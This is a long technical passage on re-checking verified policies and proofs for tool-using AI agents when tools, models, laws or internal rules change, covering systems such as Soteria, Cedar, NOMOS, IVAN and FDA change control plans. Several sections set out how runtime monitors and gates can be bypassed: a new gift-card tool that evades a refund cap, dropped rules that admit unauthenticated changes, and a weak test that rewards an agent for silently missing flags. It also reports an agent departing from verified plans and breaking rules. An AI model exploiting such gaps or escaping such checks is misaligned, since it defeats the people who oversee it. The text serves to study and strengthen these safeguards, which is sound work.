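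Sometimes nobody can tell whether a change affects an assumption. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), which applies the method to agents' stored skills, treats an unresolved assumption as changed and rechecks every obligation that depends on it. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) does the same with changes whose impact is unknown.

### Replacing a tool without redoing the proof

Many changes to a tool can't affect a proof, because the proof uses only a few facts about the tool. A contract states those facts. Its precondition describes the inputs on which the tool is guaranteed to work, and its postcondition describes what is then true of the results. Write *Pre* and *Post* for the old tool's contract and *Pre′* and *Post′* for the new one's. A proof that uses the tool only through its contract survives the change if

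*Pre* ⇒ *Pre′*

*Pre* ∧ *Post′* ⇒ *Post*

In words, the new tool accepts every input the old one accepted, and on those inputs it guarantees at least what the old one did about the results. Suppose the refund tool accepted amounts up to 500 and returned a confirmation number. A version that accepts amounts up to 1,000 and returns a confirmation number and a date meets both conditions. A version that requires a reason code violates the condition on inputs. One that sometimes returns "pending" without a confirmation number violates the condition on results.

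*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to agents' plans. Before the agent acts, it writes a plan that lists the stages of the task, the tool calls and the conditions for each branch. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then checks the plan. In one example, an airline allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but only if the customer hasn't yet flown any part of the trip. The agent drafts a plan to look up the booking, work out its age and cancel it. Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs, because no step checks for completed flights.

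The check works through the plan one call at a time. Write Σ for the facts established by the time the agent reaches a certain call, and *g* for the condition on that branch. The verifier must show that

Σ ∧ *g* ⇒ *Pre*

It then adds *Post* to the established facts and moves on. If a new version of the tool meets the contract rule, Σ ∧ *g* still implies *Pre* and therefore *Pre′*, so the call remains valid. The facts established after the call are at least as strong as before, so later calls remain valid too.

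Soteria treats standard procedures in the same way. A "cancel" procedure is a small plan with its own contract, and a larger plan that uses it relies only on that contract. If the airline's booking lookup changes in a way that breaks the lookup's contract, the company has to verify the cancel procedure again. If the procedure still meets its own contract, the proofs of the larger plans that use it remain valid. For a rule about the whole conversation, such as a cap on total refunds, the company has to include the cap in the contracts or enforce it while the agent runs, because the proof of the larger plan doesn't cover the calls inside the procedure.

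The contract rule protects Soteria's checks on what must be true after a call, but not its checks that some outcome is still possible. For example, Soteria rejects plans with a branch that can never run. Suppose a plan has a branch for "pending" refunds and a new version of the refund tool always pays immediately. The new tool guarantees more than the old one, but the "pending" branch can no longer run, so the plan fails the check, even though the unused branch is harmless.

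All of this assumes that the tool behaves as its contract specifies. Soteria compares each reply with the postcondition and stops the run if they disagree, because an assumption of the proof is then false. This can reveal a hidden change, but only after the call has taken effect, and only if the change shows in the reply. A refund tool that switched from cents to dollars would trigger the check only if its reply included the amount it had paid.

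In tests on 207 tasks, Soteria's agents broke none of the formal rules. With plan verification but no monitor to block forbidden calls, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules 12 times in 50 airline tasks, because some plans never passed verification and the agent could depart from those that did. Adding the monitor brought the number to zero.

### When accepting more inputs is dangerous

The contract rule lets a new tool accept inputs that the old one rejected. This doesn't affect the proof of a plan, because every call in the plan already satisfied the old precondition. But the certificate for the refund policy covers every call that any model might make, including calls the old tool would have rejected.

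A refund of minus 200 satisfies the rule "less than 500". Suppose the old refund tool rejected negative amounts, and the retailer relied on this to prove that the agent can never take money from a customer. The provider then releases a version that accepts negative amounts and treats them as charges. Every refund that worked before still has the same result, so the new version passes the contract rule, even though the agent can now charge a customer $200.

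A proof that nothing harmful is possible needs a different condition. Write *E*(*x*) for the set of effects that the old tool could have on call *x*, and *E′*(*x*) for the new tool's. The set is empty if the tool refuses the call. The proof survives if, for every call *x* that the policy permits,

*E′*(*x*) ⊆ *E*(*x*)

The two kinds of proof therefore respond differently to a change in what the tool accepts:

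| Change to the tool | Proof that the agent's calls succeed | Proof that no harmful effect is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts more inputs | Survives | Needs rechecking |
| Refuses more inputs | Needs rechecking | Survives |
| Allows fewer outcomes | Survives | Survives |
| Allows more outcomes | Needs rechecking | Needs rechecking |

The retailer can avoid some of this rechecking by enforcing the old precondition itself. Soteria's monitor checks each call against the recorded precondition before sending it. If that precondition requires positive amounts, the monitor keeps refusing negative ones even if the provider's new version accepts them. The retailer should therefore keep the old precondition on record until it has repeated the safety proofs, even if the provider publishes a less strict one.

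### Twelve tools and 40 obligations

Suppose the retailer's agent has 12 tools and the retailer has proved 40 obligations about it. Three of the proofs use the tool `lookup_order`:

- The agent refunds an order only to the customer who placed it.
- A refund never exceeds the price of the order.
- The agent refunds only delivered orders.

The old version of `lookup_order` guaranteed that an order's status was either "open" or "delivered". A new version can also return "archived". This is a weaker guarantee, so the contract rule fails and the retailer looks up which proofs use the tool. It rechecks the three obligations above and keeps the proofs of the other 37. All three pass, because the policy requires the status "delivered" and an archived order doesn't have it. With a more detailed record, the retailer would have rechecked only the obligation about delivered orders, since the other two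 don't use the status.

The retailer then adds a thirteenth tool, `refund_to_gift_card`, and a rule that permits the agent to use it. One of the 40 obligations requires total refunds per customer to stay under the $1,000 limit. The policy enforces this by keeping a running total of the amounts that go through `process_refund`. None of the 40 proofs uses the new tool, which didn't exist when the retailer wrote them, so the procedure marks nothing and keeps all 40. But the agent can now refund a customer $900 through `process_refund` and another $400 to a gift card, for a total of $1,300.

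The old proof relied on an unrecorded assumption that `process_refund` is the only tool that pays customers. Any proof that only certain actions can have a given effect relies on such an assumption. For example, Sistla and colleagues' proof about confidentiality labels depends on a complete list of the actions that can raise a label.

The remedy is to record the list of tools as a separate assumption. Suppose nine of the 40 obligations are claims that something never happens, whichever tools the agent uses. Adding a tool changes the list, so the procedure marks all nine. Each needs only one extra case, to check whether the new tool can break the property. Eight pass, and the obligation about total refunds fails. The retailer repairs the policy by including gift-card refunds in the running total.

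The obligation also has to refer to all money that reaches the customer, and each tool's contract has to state whether the tool pays money. If the obligation refers only to the total paid through `process_refund`, it is still true after the change, and even rechecking all 40 obligations would find nothing wrong.

A check on individual calls can have the same gap. Soteria's monitor indexes rules by the tools they mention and skips any rule that doesn't mention the tool being called. A cap written only in terms of `process_refund` would let the gift-card refund through. Cedar gives more protection because it refuses every call that no rule permits. The agent can't use the new tool until the retailer permits it, unless an existing rule already permits all tools. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* handles the problem during review by creating new obligations whenever a change expands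 what the agent can do, even if the change affects no old obligation.

### What reuse has saved for neural networks

Neural networks show how much work reuse can save when a change isn't confined to one place. A code change usually affects a small part of a program, but compressing or retraining a network shifts weights in many layers at once, as Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. There may then be no unchanged part whose proof the verifier can keep. A policy certificate doesn't require verifying the model, so these results matter here mainly as a test of the method.

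Their tool, IVAN, builds on branch and bound. To prove that small changes to a picture can't alter its label, for example, a verifier estimates the network's output for all the changed pictures together. If the estimate is too rough to decide, the verifier splits the problem in two and tries again. IVAN saves the tree of splits from the old network, removes those that helped little, and starts verifying the new network from the ends of the remaining branches. In a small worked example, verification takes nine estimates from scratch and three with IVAN. IVAN shortens the search for good splits, but the verifier must still check every remaining branch on the new network.

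On two standard sets of image classifiers, IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than running branch and bound from scratch. On ACAS-XU, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it was 3.8 times faster than RefineZono, a verifier that also starts from scratch.

In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Olive, a tool that changes the order of checking by starting with the branches where the new network is most likely to break the property. They tested it on 15 networks, which they had altered by deleting weights or storing them less precisely. Depending on the network, Olive was on average 1.7 to 36 times as fast as branch and bound from scratch, and IVAN was 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast. Almost all of Olive's advantage over IVAN came from cases where the property had become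 false, because Olive can stop at the first counterexample. When the property still held, the two tools were about equally fast, since both had to check every branch.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measures a different kind of reuse, in which the network stays the same and only the question changes. The verifier saves combinations of the network's internal states that it has shown to be impossible. These results stay valid if the next question covers a subset of the same inputs, because whatever is impossible for the full set is also impossible for the subset. Reuse made the verifier, Marabou, 1.35 times faster on one task and 1.92 times faster on another.

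Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined templates. A template is a set of intermediate values from which the verifier has already proved the desired result. If a new question leads into that set partway through the network, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. For a network with *L* layers and a template after layer *k*, this saves time if

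ρ(*L* − *k*)/*L* > *c*

Here ρ is the share of questions that the template answers, and *c* is the average work per question of making and consulting templates, as a fraction of the work of a full check. With seven layers and a template after the third, a template that answers half the questions is worthwhile only if *c* is below about 29%.

An earlier method always placed its templates after the same layers, and in some tests it made verification up to 14% slower than no reuse. The new tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample questions and turns reuse off if it is unlikely to help. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times faster than the earlier method. An online abstract by Das and colleagues gives the figure as 1.3, but the detailed results in the full paper agree with 1.13.

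| Study | What changes between checks | Baseline | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugare and colleagues, image classifiers | The network's weights | Branch and bound from scratch | 2.4 |
| Ugare and colleagues, ACAS-XU | The network's weights | RefineZono from scratch | 3.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The network's weights | Branch and bound from scratch | 1.7 to 36, by network |
| Elsaleh and colleagues | The question | Marabou without reuse | 1.35 and 1.92 |
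| Das and colleagues | The question | Earlier template method | 1.13 |

The baselines differ too much to rank the results. FastCert's figure looks small partly because its baseline already reuses proofs. Compared with no reuse, FastCert ranged from 4% slower to 2.1 times faster. Most of the averages are still far below the 160-fold saving for ordinary code. The largest network that Zhang and colleagues tested has fewer than 7,000 neurons, so little can be inferred about what reuse would save on a language model.

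### When to recheck everything

Reuse has a cost of its own, because somebody has to build the record of dependencies and keep it accurate. *SCAFFOLD* gives a simple test. Let *V* be all the obligations, *I* those that the change may affect, and *h* the cost of maintaining and checking the record. Selective rechecking is cheaper if

Cost(*V*) > Cost(*I*) + *h*

In the `lookup_order` example, suppose each check takes time *k* and maintaining the record takes time *h*. Rechecking all 40 obligations takes 40*k*, while rechecking only the three affected ones takes 3*k* + *h*, so selective rechecking takes less time if *h* is less than 37*k*. If each check takes an engineer a day, the record is probably worth keeping. But if each obligation is a Cedar query of the kind that Torlak timed at under 40 milliseconds, checking all 40 takes less than two seconds. The retailer would then spend more time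 maintaining the record than it could save, and a gap in the record could lead it to keep a proof that no longer holds.

Rechecking everything is therefore the better default for small policies with automatic checks. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it a "strong baseline" that may be right when the model being verified is small. Soteria writes and verifies a new plan at every turn of a conversation, with a median planning time of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds depending on the model. Most of the burden is financial, as an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost 80 cents, compared with 32 cents for an agent without Soteria.

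*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reduces the computation needed for repeated checking even further. Its system turns a written policy into rules that a gate applies before each tool call. A language model proposes the rules, and an ordinary program then compares them with the tools' schemas to find rules that can't work. One proposed rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. Other rules read arguments that their tools don't have. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline's policy and 13% of those for a retailer's. The program needs no prover and takes milliseconds, so the gate repeats most of the checks every time it loads the rules.

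The checks are fast partly because they establish much less than a proof about the refund limit. They also have gaps that matter after a tool changes:

- The comparison of arguments runs only when the system first compiles the policy, so loading the rules again doesn't reveal that a provider has renamed an argument.
- The check for deadlocks looks at one rule at a time. Two rules can each block the tool that would satisfy the other, and the gate will still load them.
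- If none of the tools that could satisfy a rule exists any more, the gate drops the rule. Suppose a provider renames both lookup tools. The gate would drop the authentication rule, and the agent could then change orders for customers it hasn't identified.

A company that uses this method should treat a dropped rule as a failed check and keep the agent offline until someone has looked at it. It should also recompile the policy after any change to a tool's schema. Neither step would catch a missing rule for a new tool, because the gate allows every call that no rule blocks.

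Incremental reverification makes more sense when each check takes hours, uses expensive model calls or needs an expert. A mixed approach suits Lean proofs, because finding a proof is usually far harder than checking one. After a change, the company can recheck all the old proofs in Lean and repair only those that fail. Rechecking them all also catches broken proofs that a faulty record of dependencies would miss, but it doesn't catch a false assumption about an outside tool. The company can treat the workflow-preservation proofs of Shivakumar and colleagues the same way.

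Old proofs may help with the repairs, but the evidence is weak. In *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026), researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to prove that 12 updates to Python programs were correct, with two attempts at each update using the old proofs and two without them. It succeeded in 14 of 24 attempts with the old proofs and 10 of 24 without. The whole difference came from one program, whose old proof happened to contain information about a text-matching library. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied that information in both conditions.

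A company that rechecks selectively should still run the full set of checks from time to time, for example overnight. If an obligation marked as unaffected fails in the full run, the record is missing a dependency. The company then has to check whether the same omission hid the effects of other changes made since the last full run.

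## When the law or the organisation's rules change

A company that reruns all its proofs every night can still miss a change in the rules they cover. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) reports that in 2026 Rashie and Rashi expressed several US financial regulations as statements about AI agents that Lean can check. One of their sources was OCC Bulletin 2011-12, a bank regulator's guidance on managing models. Regulators replaced that bulletin on 17 April 2026 (Akhtyamov, 2026, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*). Lean will still accept a proof that an agent complies with the old bulletin, because nothing in the proof has changed.

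When a law or an internal rule changes, as when the finance department lowers the refund limit, the theorem remains true, but *F* no longer expresses the rule the organisation has to follow. Comparing schemas, probing tools and rechecking proofs all give the same results as on the day of approval, so they don't reveal the change. The organisation can learn of it only from the people who make or track the rules.

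Monitoring a law's text for edits helps, but the law can change while its text stays the same. A court can change how a provision applies without altering its wording, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search systems, explains. A legislature can also pass a rule that conflicts with an older one without mentioning the older one. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) calls this an implicit modification.

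### Identity checks that customers no longer needed

Guda and colleagues describe a group of agents that check applicants' identities for a US consumer-credit product. One agent coordinates others that verify documents, fetch credit-bureau data and decide whether an applicant needs extra verification. To make that last decision, the system retrieves the compliance team's written policy from a document store. It settles about four in five cases on the same day, while the earlier process typically took two to three days.

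The compliance team relaxed its policy by removing the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score. An automated feed delivered the new document, but the system couldn't use it until a person approved it, and nobody had yet. The agents kept retrieving the old version, so high-scoring applicants faced checks that the company no longer required. Neither the agents nor the monitoring software raised an alarm. Internal auditors eventually found the problem and treated it as a control failure.

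If a retailer raises its refund limit and cares only about overpayment, keeping to the old, stricter limit does no harm. In the credit case, however, the delay harmed customers, and Guda and colleagues note that regulators could regard the needless checks as an unfair practice. They don't report how long the delay lasted or how many applicants it affected. They are also inconsistent about the approval step, blaming it for the delay in one place and presenting it as part of the later repair in another.

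These agents were reading prose, but a formally verified policy would also have gone on requiring the extra checks until someone replaced it.

The remedy that Guda and colleagues propose relies on effective dates. Their basic procedure finds the policies for the task and jurisdiction, and keeps each policy *p* that meets the condition

approved(*p*) ∧ start(*p*) ≤ now ≤ end(*p*)

The system uses the approved document with the highest version number. In the failure, the old document was still the highest approved version, although the compliance team had retired the rule in it. Guda and colleagues would therefore give the compliance team's dates priority over the approval record. If a new version has arrived but nobody has approved it, the system would treat the current one as about to expire and send the affected cases to a person. This keeps the approval step, which protects against faulty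 documents, but slow approval would then create a queue of cases for staff instead of an unnoticed error.

The same paper proves that an auditing program passes a case exactly when the case's records satisfy five controls, one of which is the use of the current policy. The proof assumes that the document store correctly records which policy is current. If that record is wrong, the program could pass the case of every applicant who went through an unnecessary check.

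### Two versions in force at once

Effective dates are more complicated when a new rule starts to apply to different people on different days. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* distinguishes between the dates when a law enters into force, when it starts to apply, and when the official system records it. A company has a fourth date, when its enforcement point starts using the new rule.

If a lower refund limit applies from 1 January, the retailer can write and prove the new policy in December. It should put an end date of 31 December on the old certificate and switch policies at midnight. Switching early would not risk overpayment, but it would deny customers refunds they are still entitled to.

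Some policy languages can't express a start date. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a system that translates prose into the policy format of a US government standard. The system can record a condition such as "after registration closes", but the language that enforces the policy doesn't support conditions, so the system writes them as comments. A permission meant to start in January would therefore take effect immediately. The researchers also tried a stricter export that omits conditional permissions, but this means those requests are refused even when the condition is true.

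The European Union's new consumer credit directive shows how two versions can apply side by side. It repealed the old directive from 20 November 2026, but not for everyone, according to the text in LawPlayer's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 47*:

| Credit agreement | Which directive governs it |
|---|---|
| Made after 20 November 2026 | The new one |
| Already running on that date, with a fixed end | The old one, until the agreement ends |
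| Already running on that date, open-ended | The old one, plus Articles 23, 24, 28 and 39 and part of Article 25 of the new one |

A lender's agent may therefore have to apply the old rules for years after their repeal, and for some customers it has to combine them with the new ones. A program that always picks the latest version in force would apply the new directive to every customer, which would be wrong for most agreements that were already running.

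The property has to depend on the agreement. Write *old*(*x*) if agreement *x* was already running on 20 November 2026, and leave the open-ended agreements aside. The lender then needs to prove, for every agreement *x*, that

(*old*(*x*) ⇒ *F*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)) ∧ (¬*old*(*x*) ⇒ *F*<sub>2</sub>(*x*))

where *F*<sub>1</sub> expresses the old rules and *F*<sub>2</sub> the new ones. The proof also needs a new assumption, that the agreement's date is correct, so the enforcement point should take the date from the lender's records and not from the model.

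Whoever writes the formal rule should work from the law itself. *European Union* (Bandini, 2023), a summary for the US Library of Congress, describes the old directive as still covering agreements made between the new directive's entry into force and 20 November 2026. The legal article has no such starting date. A policy based on the summary would fail to apply the old directive to a 2019 loan that a customer is still repaying.

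### Repeal with and without effect on the past

Governatori and Rotolo distinguish two ways of removing a rule. Abrogation normally ends the rule from that point on and leaves its past effects in place. Annulment removes both the rule and its past effects, as if the rule had never applied.

In their example, a rule from 2006 classes anyone with an annual income below €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people a free council house. In 2007 the authorities replace the income rule with one that sets the limit at €3,000, and they add a right to medical aid for needy people. Consider someone who earns €4,000 and moved into a council house in 2006. If the authorities annul the old income rule, this person was never needy and loses the right to the house. If they abrogate it with effect back to 2006, lawyers may argue that the person keeps the house. But the label "needy" shouldn't carry over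 into 2007, because the person would then qualify for medical aid meant for people with incomes below €3,000.

An agent's stored data can contain labels of this kind, such as "verified" or "eligible" on a customer record. After a repeal, someone has to decide whether the label is still valid and which later decisions may use it. In the second part of their work, Governatori and Rotolo give a logic for annulment that withdraws every conclusion that depended on the removed rule, unless another rule independently supports it.

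They also argue that retroactive changes require two timelines. Write *r*<sub>*t*</sub>@*v* for the content of rule *r* at time *t*, as seen from version *v* of the legal system. Suppose that in July the retailer's finance department lowers the refund limit to $300 with effect from 1 May. Then

*limit*<sub>May</sub>@June = 500

*limit*<sub>May</sub>@July = 300

Both lines are true, and the retailer needs both. It needs the first to show an auditor whether the agent followed its instructions when it paid $450 in May, and the second to show whether the retailer should now review that payment. If the retailer overwrites the old limit, it can answer only the second question. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, later found that simpler methods of revising a set of rules can capture some important aspects of these changes, under certain restrictions.

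A certificate that goes stale in June normally still covers refunds made in May, but not when the rule change is retroactive. The certificate wasn't faulty in May, but the retailer now has to recheck every refund above $300 since the start of May. A revised policy can't do this, because an enforcement point acts only on new calls. The retailer needs a log that shows which version of the policy allowed each payment. Guda and colleagues' system records the policy document's identifier, a fingerprint of its version and the time of retrieval.

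Even when a change is not retroactive, there is still the question of which date determines whether the old or new rule applies. In Governatori and Rotolo's tax example, people with an income above $100,000 pay a top rate of 50%, until an amendment on 15 February reduces it to 30%. Someone who files a return on 20 January is taxed at the 50% rate, while someone with the same income who files after the amendment is taxed at 30%. For a refund, the relevant date could be the date of the order, the customer's request or the payment, and the written rule should specify which.

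### A simulated lender adapts to new rules

A company could let software adjust its agent after a rule changes, if a gate tests each adjustment first. Akhtyamov simulated this for a lender's compliance checks. The software could edit the agent's harness, meaning its instructions and the way it uses tools, but not the model.

Each case in the simulation is an alert that a name matches, for example, an official list or critical press coverage. The case also records the chain of companies through which that person holds a stake. Under the old rule, the agent should flag the case if the type of match counts and the person's stake in the first company is at least 25%. After 70% of the 23,000 alerts, the rule changes in one of three ways:

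- The threshold rises to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- Fewer types of match count.
- The threshold applies to the effective stake, which is the product of all the stakes along the chain. Someone who owns 40% of a company that owns half of another has an effective stake of 20%.

Akhtyamov tested three degrees of each change, with ten runs for each degree. In all 90 runs, the old harness flagged too many cases after the change.

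The agent applied a fixed rule instead of using a language model, and 2% of its results were reversed at random to imitate mistakes. The software that proposed changes also used no language model. It picked edits at random from a set list that included the check on effective stakes. The experiment therefore tests the gate but does not test whether a language model could think of the right change.

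The gate compares the current harness with a proposed one on half of the stored past cases. Suppose the proposal is meant to reduce false alarms. Let *n* be the number of cases that the agent should clear, *b* the number of those that only the new harness gets right, and *c* the number that only the current harness gets right. The improvement is

*g* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

with estimated variance

*v* = (*b* + *c*)/*n*<sup>2</sup> − (*b* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>/*n*<sup>3</sup>

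Let *r* be the share of all the cases the current harness gets right that the new one would get wrong. The gate admits the proposal only if

*g* − 1.96√*v* > 0 and *r* ≤ 0.005

The first condition requires an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. The second allows the new harness to get wrong at most one in 200 of the decisions that were correct before.

In one run, the software proposed ignoring matches with official lists. Among 4,561 cases that the agent should clear, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, which lowered the false-alarm rate by 6.2 percentage points and met the first condition. But it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct decisions (12.9%) wrong, mostly by clearing people whom the agent should flag, so the gate rejected it. The gate later accepted the switch to effective stakes, which lowered the false-alarm rate by 26.3 points and made only 0.31% of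 correct decisions wrong.

Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a weaker test that admits any change which reduces the errors staff can see in recent cases:

| | With the gate | With the weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that were harmful on held-out past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 of 90 | 49 of 90 |

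The weaker test fails because staff review every flag but only 5% of cleared cases. They see nearly all the false alarms but very few of the cases the agent should have flagged and didn't, so an agent that stops flagging appears to improve. In the middle version of the change to match types, the agent ended up missing 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, on average, while its false alarm rate was as low as a perfectly updated system's.

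The figure of zero harmful changes is weaker evidence than it looks. The held-out cases were every second case from the same stream, so a change that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. On later alerts, which are a more informative test, the gated system missed about 2% of flags, the same as a system given the correct rule immediately.

### Past cases need new labels

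These results depend on changing the answers stored with the cases, which were correct under the old rule. When Akhtyamov left those answers in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the 470 that contained the exactly correct harness.

The same thing would happen to the retailer if it lowered its refund limit to $300. Its old tests list a $450 refund as correctly allowed, so they would mark the new policy wrong for correctly refusing it. This would happen with every correct change in behaviour until someone updated the expected answers.

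Akhtyamov's solution is to write the new rule as a short program and apply it to the facts of each stored case. This avoids relabelling thousands of cases by hand, but someone has to write the program, and if the program is wrong, the gate will favour changes that reproduce the mistake. The program also has to follow transitional rules. A lender that relabelled all its running loans under the new EU directive would train its agent to apply the wrong law to them.

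Tests for workflow preservation, and any other examples whose outcomes a revision must not change, need the same treatment. *VEPA* (2026), a system that repairs formal rules for agents, gives a language model one set of examples to fix and another whose outcomes must stay the same. After a change in the law, some examples in the second set may belong in the first.

Even with the right labels, the gate sometimes blocked correct changes. In the most extreme version of the switch to effective stakes, it rejected the exactly correct harness 24 times, and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. False alarms stayed at 18.1% on average, compared with 2.1% for a perfectly updated system. The correct change altered so many decisions that the 2% random error rate alone pushed the share of spoiled decisions above the 0.5% limit. When Akhtyamov raised the limit to 1%, all ten runs recovered and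 the gate still admitted no harmful changes. The best limit therefore depends on how noisy the agent is. A formal policy gives the same answer every time, so a company that tests one against correct labels can set the limit to zero.

### Translating a changed text again

Once the new text is final, it has to be translated into formal rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes using a language model to draft rules in Cedar from the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the written policy. Ordinary software then checks the draft for syntax errors, schema mismatches, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second language model judges whether the draft means the same as the text. Only the second check could catch that "less than 500" is a poor translation of "$500 or less", and it isn't guaranteed to.

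Mondl and colleagues tested the system on an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. Other researchers had written safeguards by hand for 23 of those rules. Mondl and colleagues added rules taken from the tools' code to the translated policy, then replayed recorded runs against it. On ordinary tasks, Cedar blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Many of these refusals may be correct, since the policy requires confirmation before any such change. However, a faulty translation that refused every change would have scored at least as well, so the test shows little about accuracy. It also doesn't cover editing a sentence of the policy and translating it again.

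That matters because a model that translates the whole document again can change rules nobody asked it to change, as *AutoCedar* warns. In its tests on 200 short policies, a model that translated directly from prose produced a policy equivalent to the correct one in 132 cases. The AutoCedar system, using the same model, did so in 178. These figures are for first translations, and none of the studies measures how often a second translation alters unrelated rules. But direct translation was wrong in about a third of these tests, so a company shouldn't assume that repeating it will leave the other rules unchanged.

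AutoCedar limits how much has to be approved again after a change by translating each requirement separately and asking a reviewer to approve each translation. In its example, a musician's website lets "the producer" download tracks, and the reviewer decides that this should mean only the producer of the track's album. That requirement alone loses its approval. The system then writes a new policy and checks it against all the approved translations.

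This protects the requests that the approved pieces settle. Where the document leaves a request open, the system may allow or refuse it, so a new policy can treat that request differently from the old one and still pass every check. AutoCedar also can't yet resume work on an edited document, so the company has to enter a change in the law as a correction to the old text.

Habib and colleagues also translate one sentence at a time. Their model receives each sentence with the two before it, and a rule-based program assembles the results. Editing a sentence should therefore affect the translation of at most three sentences, unless the edited sentence is also one of the model's worked examples. Each rule carries the identifier of its source sentence, so a reviewer can find the rules that an edit affects. The system then translates each rule back into English and uses a model to check whether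 the source sentence supports it. The system mistranslated 31 of 714 sentences. The check caught 26 of these errors and sent 10.5% of all sentences to a person for review. The format includes a way to update a policy piece by piece, but the study did not use it.

*VEPA* instead instructs the model to patch the existing rules with as few changes as possible. The examples that must stay the same offer some protection, but only for the kinds of request they include.

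For Cedar policies, a company can check the unaffected rules directly. Let *D* be the set of requests that the edit is supposed to affect. The old policy *P* and the new policy *P′* should agree on everything else:

[*P*] \ *D* = [*P′*] \ *D*

To test this, the company can add a temporary rule to both policies that forbids every request in *D*, then use Cedar's analysis program to check whether the resulting policies are equivalent. If the retailer lowers its limit to $300, *D* contains the refunds above $300. If the new translation also drops the condition that only John may issue refunds, the comparison would reveal a request that the two policies treat differently, such as a $50 refund by another employee. If the retailer had defined *D* as all refunds, the temporary rule would have hidden that mistake.

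## Approving changes in advance: the medical-device model

After a changed tool, model or rule passes its checks, someone still has to decide whether the agent may keep working, and the next change may arrive before they do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faced this problem with software that improves after it goes on sale, so it approves some changes before the maker makes them.

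FDA evaluates a device at one point and expects it to stay largely the same in use, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A maker generally must submit a new application before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This causes little trouble when a device's design stays fixed for years, but a company can retrain a model that spots deteriorating patients whenever hospitals supply more data, and each retraining could count as a significant change. If so, the company must submit a new application each time or leave the model unchanged.

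In an April 2019 discussion paper, FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the maker sets out what it will change and how it will test the result. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the device statute. Under that section, a change consistent with a plan FDA has authorised needs no new application. The section covers all devices, not only those with AI (Paulsen, Drzewiecki and Ryans, 2024, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, FDA webinar). FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, reissued it on 18 August 2025.

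The current version of the guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which has the same title as the 2024 version. In its summary of the current version, FDA lists the same three parts of a plan and the same three routes to market as in the 2024 version, and announces no change to what a plan should contain. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, also describe a decision flowchart and example scenarios, which are both in the 2024 version too. Unlike section 515C, the guidance is not binding.

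### The three parts of a plan

A plan starts with a description of modifications, which lists each change the maker intends to make, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The 2024 text recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The list should also specify whether software or a person will put each change into effect, how often, and whether every device will get the same update or each hospital will get its own.

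The modification protocol then describes how the maker will carry out each change. The first of its four components covers data. The maker explains how it will collect new cases and keep the test cases away from the people developing the model, because a model can score well on cases it has already learned from. The test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases.

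The retraining component specifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or drift in the data. The performance evaluation component covers the study design, measurements, statistical tests and pass marks. The evaluation has to test the abilities the change might damage as well as those it should improve. The update procedures specify how the new version reaches users, what the maker tells them, and how the maker will watch for problems. FDA also suggests considering criteria for going back to the previous version.

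The third part of the plan is the impact assessment. For each change, the maker compares the changed device with the unchanged one and weighs the benefits against the risks, including unintended bias. The maker also has to consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

A table links the list of changes to the protocol. FDA's sample has three changes and nine methods, each labelled with a letter:

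| | Data | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification 1 | A | D | G | J |
| Modification 2 | A | E | H | J |
| Modification 3 | B | F | I | J |

Two of the three changes use the same data collection method, and all three follow the same update procedure, but each has its own performance test. A reviewer can see immediately if a change has no test.

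FDA asks makers to test a new version against both the previous version and the original device. If a plan allowed each update to be up to *z* percentage points less sensitive than the version before it, *n* updates could reduce sensitivity by *nz* points even if each one passed. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original keeps the total permitted loss at *z* points, however many updates there are. Section 515C protects against a similar accumulation of losses between products. A company that seeks clearance on the basis that its product is equivalent to an existing device must compare it with the version FDA reviewed, not a version that the existing device's maker has since changed under a plan.

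### What a plan cannot cover

By law, every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also expects most plans not to change the indications for use (the conditions and patients the device is for), because it finds such changes hard to judge in advance. A change that suits one device's plan may be too risky for another's.

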